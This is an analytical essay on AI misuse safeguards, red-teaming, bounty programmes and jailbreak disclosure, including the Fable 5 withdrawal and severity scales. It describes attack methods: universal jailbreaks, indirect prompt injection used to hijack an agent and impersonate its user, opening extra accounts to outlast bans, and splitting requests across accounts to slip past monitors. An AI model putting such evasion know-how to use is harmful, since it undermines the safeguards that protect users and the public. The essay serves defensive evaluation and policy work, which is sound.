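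### The defenders' reply: cost and delay

Developers of commercial safeguards mostly do not claim to stop every attacker. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, it said that no single safeguard is enough against determined or adaptive misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that other slices may cover. On this view, a safeguard succeeds if it makes misuse slow, expensive and risky enough that few people manage it.

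Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, turn this view into an argument that a developer could test. They consider novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. In simplified form, the risk is

*N* × *H* × Σ *w*(*t*) × *s*(*t*).

Here *N* is the number of attempts, *H* is the harm from a successful one, *w*(*t*) is the share of novices who would work for a time *t*, and *s*(*t*) is their chance of success in that time. An AI assistant raises *s*(*t*), and safeguards lower it again by using up the novice's time. If someone is willing to work for 20 weeks and spends 15 of them looking for jailbreaks, five are left for the project.

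The developer would measure that lost time by having red-teamers try to get a set of harmful requests answered. To keep the test practical, it would add the time they would have lost to a ban instead of banning their accounts. It would then compare the risk with and without the assistant. This safety case can hold even if a jailbreak exists, as long as finding it takes long enough.

Nasr and colleagues set a higher standard. Cryptography also relies on attacks being difficult, but breaking a good cipher takes more computation than any existing technology can supply. They argue that a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day offers no comparable protection. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, so the disagreement is mainly about whom the safeguard needs to stop. The reply to them depends on whether layers, monitoring and attackers' lack of skill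 make attacks difficult enough.

### Do several layers fail separately?

Layers help most when they make different mistakes. Suppose that two layers let through shares *p₁* and *p₂* of a set of attacks, and that *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. The share that gets through both is

*p₁p₂* + *ρ*√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*)).

If two layers of defence each let through 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 1% of attacks pass both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% pass both, and with a correlation of 1 the second layer adds nothing.

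*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) used this formula to study seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, a small model from 2023. With no safeguard, the model answered 74% of harmful requests under adaptive attacks. The best single safeguard, a classifier that checks both requests and answers, reduced this to 3%. All seven together reduced it to about 2%, but the difference between 3% and 2% was too small to distinguish from chance.

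The best of the other six safeguards let through 65% on its own, and all six together still let through 57%. Combining the results of separate tests had given an estimate of 47%, which overstated how much the six block together.

All seven layers together also refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 26 for the best classifier alone and eight for the unprotected model. These prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones, so the refusal rate for ordinary users would be lower.

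Some layers failed because they had only learned to recognise harmful requests in their plain form. One probe of the model's internal activity scored 0.93 at separating plain harmful prompts from harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it blocked only 30 of 800 attack prompts. The best classifier's performance also depended on the type of attack. It let through 19% of attacks of a second type, which had a thirtieth of the search budget.

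Alotaibi and Ahmed could not show that any pair of safeguards shared a particular flaw. The safeguards' failures coincided about as much as the results of two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model, mostly because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Combining better safeguards might work better, and Anthropic found that its probe and its separate classifier made usefully different mistakes. But even combinations of strong classifiers need to be tested with attacks tailored to them. In *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a pipeline of classifiers that had stopped every earlier attack on a set of catastrophic-misuse requests failed 71% of the time against an attack designed for such pipelines.

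OpenAI's argument that each step of a harmful project is another chance to block it also depends on failures being independent. If a project takes ten steps and each has an independent 80% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that none is blocked is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A universal jailbreak makes that chance higher, because an attack that works on one step will probably work on the next.

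### Does monitoring catch the failed tries?

Adaptive attacks usually involve many failures, and a provider can watch for them. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability *p*, and that each failure leads to a ban with probability *q*. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*).

If *q* is 5%, an attack that works on 10% of tries succeeds before a ban 69% of the time. If a better classifier cuts *p* to 0.5%, the figure falls to 9%. An imperfect classifier and an imperfect monitor can therefore be much stronger together than either is alone. However, an attacker can open more accounts. With seven independent accounts, the chance of at least one success rises to 49%, so the benefit depends heavily on identity checks that make new accounts hard to get.

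AISI's own result gives this argument some support. AISI attacked OpenAI's classifier from accounts exempt from bans, and it notes that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. It doubts that better classifiers alone can stop its method, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions. OpenAI says it improved how its safeguards for Astra handle context from other conversations.

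Monitoring works only if the system detects an attacker's failed attempts, or at least the pattern of requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that misuse spread over many harmless-looking questions escaped detectors that read one prompt at a time. Defences that tracked all of a user's questions showed promise, but an attacker could still split the questions among several accounts or companies. Someone who develops an attack on a downloaded model also leaves no failed attempts for the provider to see.

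### Are most attackers novices?

The argument that defences help by making attacks take more time and effort is strongest for people working alone without much skill. AISI says its method took months of research and development, whereas Anthropic designed Constitutional Classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with less time and fewer queries. The expert time needed for a jailbreak also rose from ten minutes on one model to seven hours on another, which would mean a much longer delay for a novice.

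But once an expert shares a jailbreak, novices can copy it instead of finding their own. Clymer and colleagues account for this with a hypothetical developer that watches social media, buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them, and retrains its safeguards every 24 hours. The developer must also show that the risk would stay acceptable for a month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, since a repair may take that long.

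These conditions are demanding, and the safety case is a worked example that does not show that any company meets them. It also depends on estimates of how many people would attempt serious harm and how long they would persist, which are much harder to measure than an attack success rate. The reply is plausible for novices attacking a hosted model with fast repairs and good monitoring, but much less convincing for a well-funded group that can spend months on an attack and keep it secret.

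### What the reply cannot do for open-weight models

Almost none of this protects an open-weight model, which people can run without classifiers, bans or later repairs. They lose only computing time when an attack fails. Clymer and colleagues leave these models out of their safety case but mention that a developer might instead argue that open release makes society more resilient.

Open-weight models also limit how long a closed model's safeguards can delay an attacker. In July 2026, AISI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An attacker who cannot jailbreak a closed model may therefore only need to wait for an open one with similar abilities, at least in cybersecurity.

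The remaining option is to remove certain material from the training data so that the model doesn't learn the dangerous ability in the first place. In October 2026 AISI assessed this approach for open-weight models that work with proteins. It found the filtering effective and selective, but the effect might not last if someone trains the model further.

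## Does open testing find what closed testing misses?

Outsiders have repeatedly broken safeguards that developers had already tested. It is harder to tell whether they succeeded because the testing was open, since the developers had chosen many of them, and they differed from the developers' own staff in skill, pay, time and access.

A developer decides separately who may take part in testing, how much of the system they can see, and who learns the results. A contest can be open to anyone while almost every successful attack stays secret.

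### The argument for open testing

The argument has four premises:

1. More testers, with more varied backgrounds, find more weaknesses.
2. Outsiders don't share the blind spots of the people who built a safeguard, or their interest in releasing a product on time.
3. Published results let other people check a company's claims and let other developers copy defences that work.
4. Developers repair the weaknesses they learn about.

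If all four hold, open testing should leave safeguards stronger than closed testing on the same budget.

The number of testers could affect whether an attack is found. Suppose that one person in 200 would think of a particular attack. A team of ten has about a 5% chance of including such a person (1 − 0.995¹⁰), while a crowd of 339 has about an 82% chance. The 5% estimate may be too high for a team whose members all learned the job together, because they may think of similar attacks.

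Some companies with large internal teams accept part of this argument. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, a July 2026 post, argues that no single internal team can supply all the languages, regional knowledge and specialist skills that testing now requires.

The conflict of interest matters most when a finding should stop a release. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, point out that internal testers may never recommend stopping one. Outside testers might, but they often have no power to enforce it.

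Most of this supports using outside testers, and a company could get many of the benefits by inviting 300 varied people. Open entry adds people nobody would have known to invite. Publication lets outsiders check the findings, though a company could also publish what its invited testers found.

### The argument for fewer testers with more access

A member of the public sees only a finished product that answers or refuses. Anthropic gave government testers versions of its models with no safeguards, some safeguards and all safeguards, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then refine it as the protections increased. It also gave them lists of known vulnerabilities and the exact criteria for prohibited requests, which narrowed their search.

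An unprotected model also helps testers judge how well a jailbreak worked. Without its answers for comparison, it is hard to tell whether a jailbroken answer contains most of the dangerous detail or very little of it. A company can't give that model to the public, because it would provide the help that the safeguards exist to block.

Restricted testing also lets government testers draw on knowledge of weapons and intelligence that they could not use in a public contest, some of which requires a security clearance. Keeping the group small makes it less likely that a working method leaks before the developer has fixed the weakness.

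Even selected outsiders can misuse their access. In Anthropic's later bounty rounds, Cunningham and colleagues suspected that some participants were using the programme for something other than red-teaming. They counted queries only from participants whose requests the classifier refused more than 5% of the time. They also replaced general credits with access to a designated model.

Testers with deep access may find attacks that criminals could not develop. OpenAI says that some of the failures found in its testing with AISI would be much harder to find without the institute's access and skill. Such attacks are still worth finding because designs leak, and a developer that waits for attackers to learn the design will have less time to repair it. Secrecy may not help much anyway, since most of the automated attacks that Nasr and colleagues made on MELON succeeded even without knowledge of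 its design.

Depth also matters when an attack takes a long time to develop. The one attack that got answers to all eight questions past Anthropic's exchange classifier took 100 hours. A crowd of any size would probably miss it if each member spent only an afternoon on the problem.

### A private bounty and a public demonstration

Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers with an invited group and then with the public, which is the closest available to a direct comparison of closed and open testing. Sharma and colleagues describe the invited bounty in detail, and Anthropic published the results of the public demonstration.

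| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days, February 3–10, 2025 |
| People | 405 invited from 800 applicants, 183 active | 13,960 in all, 339 of whom passed at least one question |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242–7,417) | 3,700 by the 339, over 10,000 in all |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
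| Feedback | Usually one retry after learning which answers passed | An automated grader that people could run again |
| Top reward | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days of the demonstration. Four participants, one of them a two-person team, did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak. It considered another's jailbreak borderline, because the attacker supplied parts of the last answer and changed the method considerably for some questions. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their jailbreaks did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

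It is tempting to conclude that the public found in a week what selected experts had missed in two months. But one success against none is very weak evidence. If both groups had the same chance of success per hour, and exactly one universal jailbreak turned up in the 8,420 hours of serious work, the chance that it would come from the demonstration is

3,700 ÷ (3,700 + 4,720) = 44%.

Counting all of the roughly 10,000 hours of public effort raises this to about 68%. Either way, the result is what one would expect if openness made no difference.

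The two groups also attacked different systems. The bounty used the prototype that refused far too many ordinary requests, and Anthropic made its classifiers much more permissive before the public demonstration. The public had to get the model to answer fewer questions, on a narrower subject, and got quicker feedback. Anthropic says the grader made the demonstration easier than a real attack, because a criminal could check an answer only by trying to follow it. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have updated them as attacks appeared.

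Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day of the demonstration, and the first complete successes came on the sixth. The prizes may have attracted stronger attackers or kept people trying, but the attacks may also have just taken that long to develop.

The bounty result was less favourable to the defence than "no universal jailbreak" suggests. Of the 113 reports submitted, nine got answers to more than six of the ten questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Those nine would count as universal under Anthropic's looser general definition, and they are the sort of partial result Willison thought the original rule overlooked. However, when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report got answers to more than five questions.

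The demonstration is better evidence against relying on closed automated tests. Sharma and colleagues had tested their later chemical-weapons classifiers with thousands of computer-generated attacks, and no single technique got answers to all ten of their questions. They took this as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks. The demonstration probably used those classifiers, since both covered chemical weapons. If so, people found the kind of attack that the automated tests had missed within a week of trying, though an invited group might have found it too.

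### Who broke the 2026 system?

No participant in Anthropic's bounty found a universal jailbreak that got all eight questions answered on the company's two-stage classifier system. In 2026, outside experts who were not working through the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the system, and Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Unlike the earlier comparison, this one involves a single system. But the paper does not name the experts or say how many hours they spent, what access they had or whether anyone paid them. Its acknowledgements list AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI as testers of various versions of the classifiers, so the successful attackers may well have been invited. If so, the case favours invited specialists over an invited crowd and is not evidence about open testing.

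Automation alone could explain the difference. A person writing prompts by hand can try only a few hundred variations a day, while a program can try many thousands and use each result to choose the next. AISI's automated method later found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers after months of research. Few bounty participants could spend months working for an uncertain prize, even with a maximum reward of $35,000.

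From the two-stage system onwards, Anthropic also gave bounty participants practice questions and the grading criteria, and Cunningham and colleagues say that this improved the quality of submissions. It slightly raised the payment for each answer with at least 75% of the detail in an unprotected model's answer, and moved money from narrow attacks to universal ones. An open programme could make the same changes, so some of the apparent advantage of invited experts may come from their instructions and incentives.

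Bounty participants also failed to get all eight questions answered on the final system, which includes the probe, and Cunningham and colleagues don't mention any outside experts breaking it. Given what happened to the previous version, a bounty that produces no universal jailbreak is weak evidence that specialists couldn't find one.

### What government testers achieved

The best-documented repairs, including Anthropic's redesign of its classifiers, followed attacks by invited government testers. Anthropic and OpenAI described this work on the same day in September 2025.

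In July 2025, a mixed team at CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. The flaws at first looked impossible to exploit, but the team combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the whole sequence worked about half the time. An attacker could have used this to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

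The victim would have been the user, so these were not jailbreaks. They are still relevant to the argument for outside testing, because CAISI attacked a product that OpenAI had already tested and released. The attack required both ordinary software security expertise and knowledge of how language models fail, and a team with only one of these might have dismissed the flaws as harmless.

Close contact made the work with AISI more productive. AISI's testers and OpenAI's engineers met about weekly from May to August 2025. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. The testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations and turn off some safeguards to examine the others. During critical periods, Anthropic was in daily contact with its government testers. It would be hard to give thousands of anonymous contestants this kind of access.

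According to OpenAI, the AI Security Institute (AISI) believed that the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger. The governments' own statements add little. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and NIST, which houses CAISI, mentions concrete security improvements. Both refer readers to the companies for details, and neither company published success rates for the same attacks before and after the repairs. There is good evidence that specific flaws existed and were fixed, but it is much less clear how much harder the next jailbreak became.

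OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other internal and external testing on its biology safeguards, but it did not report which flaws each group found, so readers cannot tell which ones only AISI found.

Another weakness of invited testing is that the developer can stop inviting testers. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The UK government said it was still working closely with the company, and nobody publicly explained the decision. AISI may still get to test the model, but too late for its findings to change the safeguards before launch. Nobody needs an invitation to attack a model that is on sale, although the company's terms may forbid it.

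### What public competitions add

Early public exercises were broad but shallow. In 2023, people competed to manipulate language models in HackAPrompt, and visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference tested models from several companies. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls the DEF CON event the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever. But Feffer and colleagues report that people in such crowdsourced exercises spent only about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and that those at live events could complete just one. With so little time, they mostly tried the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce and may have left harder ones untested.

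Later contests gave participants weeks. The company Gray Swan runs the best-known ones on an online platform called the Arena. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in March and April 2025, sponsored by AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and over 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. All 22 models failed repeatedly. Some of the models were unreleased, so their developers could in principle use the results before launch.

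Another contest, in late 2025, tested only prompt injection, and a successful attack usually also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attacks of this kind would probably succeed less often, because the contest's attackers could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

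The total number of successes rose steadily with the number of attempts. This does not necessarily show that more testing finds more weaknesses, because a success may not be a new weakness. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, so the same trick in slightly different words counted again. The total would have risen in the same way if participants had found a handful of reliable tricks early on and kept reusing them. Organisers would have to count new kinds of attack to know whether a crowd is still learning anything.

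Dziemian and colleagues also found that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. This complicates the case for large crowds, because a company that already knew who those people were could hire them directly. But it might never find them without an open contest. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Open testing is partly a way to recruit for private testing. Gray Swan now invites its best contestants to private tests, where they may attack models without safeguards after signing non-disclosure agreements.

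The organisers turned the contest results into something defenders could use. From the spring 2025 contest, they selected 4,700 attacks for a benchmark and tried them on 19 models. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the contest. The organisers planned to keep this benchmark private to discourage misuse and to stop developers from tuning their models to known attacks. After the later contest, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave both government institutes the full set. They published the software for running the tests but only 95 of the successful attacks. These were all against the open-weight model Qwen, and none had worked on a closed model.

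Outsiders can enter these contests, but most of the attacks, which are the most useful results, are not public. They can check company claims by comparing the models' overall success rates, but they cannot study those attacks to build their own defences. There is also little public evidence of what the companies changed after receiving the data, so the contests show that weaknesses exist but not that finding them made any product safer.

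Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on October 20, 2026, with a prompt-injection contest called IPI Black and $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI describes the targets as production agent harnesses, meaning the software that companies ship around a model. This should make the findings more relevant to real products than findings from testing a bare model.

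Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. In the first Arena contest, in September 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. Models have since become much more robust, and setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The Arena's community of about 15,000 has not shrunk, but Fredrikson says that keeping it engaged has taken a lot of effort. A large crowd's advantage depends on how many members can still find flaws, so that advantage may shrink as safeguards improve.

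### Alliances and bounties

Some companies now pay outsiders without running a contest. Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance funds 18 university labs on six continents and lets them choose their own research. The sums can be small. The University of Washington received $25,000, according to Pistorius (2026). The alliance will also include a network of specialists who join Microsoft's own tests when its staff lack the relevant expertise. Microsoft chooses everyone involved, so this is invited testing, although the labs have more freedom than contractors would because their gifts are unrestricted.

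Microsoft has also agreed to work with both government institutes. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), the company says its work with the US institute will include shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing. If those become standard, results from different testers will be easier to compare.

OpenAI raised the top reward in its security bug bounty to as much as $172,000 in November 2026, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company was also planning a security sprint with outside researchers. The top reward is for exceptional critical flaws, and a security bounty need not cover jailbreaks, so $172,000 is not the market price of a jailbreak. Larger rewards may still draw skilled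 people from jailbreaking to ordinary software flaws if those pay better.

### Is red-teaming for show?

A company can also use red-teaming mainly to reassure people. In 2024 Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. They concluded that treating red-teaming as an answer to every possible risk "verges on security theater", meaning visible precautions that do little to improve safety.

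Their evidence was mostly about what happened after the testing. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half resulted in published examples of the harmful behaviour. Companies often left out the details of their repairs, so outsiders could not tell whether the repairs had dealt with the problem. There was also no agreement on who should do the testing, how long it should last or what a report should contain.

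This criticism also applies to open testing. A company can announce a contest and publish the number of participants without saying what it fixed. A large crowd may make the public feel safer without making the product safer. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* adds that most current efforts focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models, whereas red-teaming in the military and in cybersecurity began as a broader way of questioning a plan.

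Microsoft's internal red team answered some of the sceptics in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). The team argues that red-teaming should imitate real attacks on complete products and go beyond safety benchmarks for models alone, and it illustrates this with case studies from over 100 products. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that red-teaming is too vague to be useful, but it does less to address the conflict of interest, because the team tests its own employer's products.

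The stronger reply is that some recent exercises have led to documented repairs, such as OpenAI's one-day fix and Anthropic's redesign. Feffer and colleagues also acknowledged that in every case they studied, red-teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They noted that nobody had given a crowd open-ended instructions and much more time. Anthropic's bounties and the month-long Arena contests have since come closer to this, and some participants found attacks that took dozens of hours to develop. The complaint about secrecy has held up better, because companies still decide which findings to publish and usually publish more about the testing than about the repairs.

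### What a fair trial would look like

No study so far isolates the effect of openness, and in each comparison something else could explain the result. The public demonstration differed from the first bounty in the system tested, the questions, the feedback and the rewards. The experts who broke the two-stage classifiers had better tools than most bounty participants and perhaps better access. Government testers had inside information and months of contact with engineers, while contest participants had neither and mostly attacked different products.

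A better trial would use one safeguarded model and leave it unchanged throughout. Organisers would advertise for testers and measure every applicant's skill with the same short exercise. One group would admit anyone, while another would take only the best performers. The organisers would randomly give half of the testers in each group ordinary access and the other half the design documents and classifier scores. All the groups would have the same questions, total hours, automated tools and prize fund. The developer's own staff would work under the same limits and hand their findings to a third party before anyone else began, so that the company could not leave out what its staff had missed.

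Judges who did not know which group had submitted an attack would sort the findings into distinct weaknesses. The overlap would help to show how many weaknesses remained. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many animals live in an area from two rounds of trapping. If the staff find *a* weaknesses, the public finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, the estimated total is

*a* × *b* ÷ *c*.

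Suppose the staff find 20 weaknesses, the public finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The public has found ten that the staff missed. The estimated total is 60, and the two groups have found 30 of them, so about 30 are still unknown. Both groups would probably tend to find the same easy weaknesses, which would make this estimate too low.

Finding more weaknesses does not necessarily produce a better defence, so the trial would need another stage. Engineers would make several copies of the safeguard and repair each using one group's findings, with the same amount of work and the same limit on false positives. New attackers would then try to break the copies without knowing which one they had. This would test whether open testing strengthens defences more than closed testing does. To measure the effect of publication separately, the organisers could show other developers the findings from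 some groups but not others, and compare how well those developers' safeguards resisted attack.

The size of such a trial may be one reason why nobody seems to have run it. Suppose attackers find 0.009 serious jailbreaks per thousand queries in one copy of the safeguard, about the rate for Anthropic's exchange classifier, and half as many in another. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the attackers would need to find about 68 serious jailbreaks in total. That would take roughly five million queries on each copy, about seven times as many as in the largest round of Anthropic's testing. At the pace of the company's most recent round, each copy would take about 44,000 hours of work.

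Testing a weaker safeguard would make the trial much cheaper, because attackers would succeed more often. Organisers could also cut costs by counting partial jailbreaks, which are more common than serious ones. But the result might not apply to the systems that matter most, because a crowd that does well against a weak safeguard might contribute little against a strong one, where successful attacks take specialists weeks.

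## When should a jailbreak be made public?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and took it offline three days later because of a jailbreak that the US government had learned about through a private warning. The episode shows how much can depend on who hears about a jailbreak first, even when the method isn't made public.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that company staff, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming the model's safeguards before release. None of them found a universal jailbreak, though they did find lesser ones. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's model card, which reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended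 it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic evidently did not count this jailbreak as universal.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, then found another bypass. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

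On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. According to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (2026), the order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that let developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government vetting before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

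### What the two sides disagreed about

The government's complaint was partly about Anthropic's conduct. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). CNAS says the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The administration described its source only as a "highly credible trusted partner".

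Anthropic's defence in its June 12 statement was mostly about the jailbreak, which it called narrow. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company complained that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It also argued that if every company had to withdraw a model over such a finding, almost all new releases would stop.

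On June 30, Anthropic mentioned the exploit code, which it had left out of its first statement, and gave details of its tests on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit demonstration.

This comparison is good evidence that the reported answers gave an attacker little new, but weaker evidence about the technique, which might have produced something worse with other software or a more persistent user. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but Anthropic ran the tests itself. On June 26, CNAS treated the jailbreak's severity as unresolved.

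Park (2026), in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, relays a *Wired* report that White House officials wanted Anthropic to make the model impossible to jailbreak before they would approve its release. Security experts said nobody could do this with current technology. CNAS agrees, explaining that a model learns only an approximate boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, so attackers can look for places where it is wrong. It adds that good defences can still make those places very hard to find.

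### The repair and its price

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may contain some information but not enough to help an attacker. It also says CAISI researchers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The 99% figure does not cover variations on the technique, and the repair also caused more false positives during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 and other models could identify the same vulnerabilities. For this technique, the repair may therefore have had more effect on which model answers than on what a user can learn.

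The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases, and tell it about malicious activity. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, reportedly because of similar cybersecurity concerns.

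### A scale for severity

Anthropic blamed part of the crisis on the lack of an agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a minor one. It published a draft scale at the start of July, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, and was developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only cyber jailbreaks and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

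Reviewers score a finding on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. The top score, 4, is for expert-level help that could have severe consequences.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or offensive tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
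- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise, the total of the four scores sets a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it, such as when nobody can fix the jailbreak soon or when it becomes much worse combined with another open finding.

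### Scoring one finding

Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to find several kinds of flaw in web software that public scanners miss. The output would save an expert a lot of time but still needs checking, so the jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain. It works on several kinds of flaw but not on other offensive tasks, so it scores 2 for breadth. An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries, so it scores 1 for ease of weaponisation. The scores are a matter of judgement, and the table is based on the assumption that every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does.

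| Axis | Reported in confidence | Method posted online | Reliable prompt posted online | Free tools catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 | 2 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1 | 1 | 4 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | 4 | Not scored |
| Result | Total of 6 | Total of 10 | Total of 13 | CJS-0 |

Posting a reliable prompt more than doubles the total score, although the model has not changed. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it could encourage researchers to publish, because their findings would be rated more severe and get a more urgent response than if they keep the prompt private. Developers could avoid this by basing repair deadlines on the score the technique would get if it leaked.

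The last column follows from measuring capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

This rule is reasonable because blocking one model achieves little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But it also makes a developer's jailbreaks look less serious when competitors release capable models with weak safeguards. If every company used the rule, each could justify rating its own jailbreaks as less severe by citing the others' models, and the total help available to attackers could keep rising without anyone recording a severe jailbreak.

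If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would score at or near zero for capability gain on Anthropic's scale, and so might be merely informational. That score would not independently support Anthropic's side of the dispute, because Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute began.

### Rival scales and the industry's version

CNAS had already proposed its own scale for the government. It would judge a jailbreak by its universality, how many people could obtain or reproduce it, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and its "depth". Depth means whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, over a conversation or throughout a long task that the model does by itself. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, although depth matters for cyberattacks, which usually take many steps.

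The two proposals also differ on who does the grading. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported attack, test it on models from across the industry and then assess the risk. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could grade its own model. The rule against lowering a provisional level gives limited protection, because the developer would also choose the four scores behind it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft but want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics.

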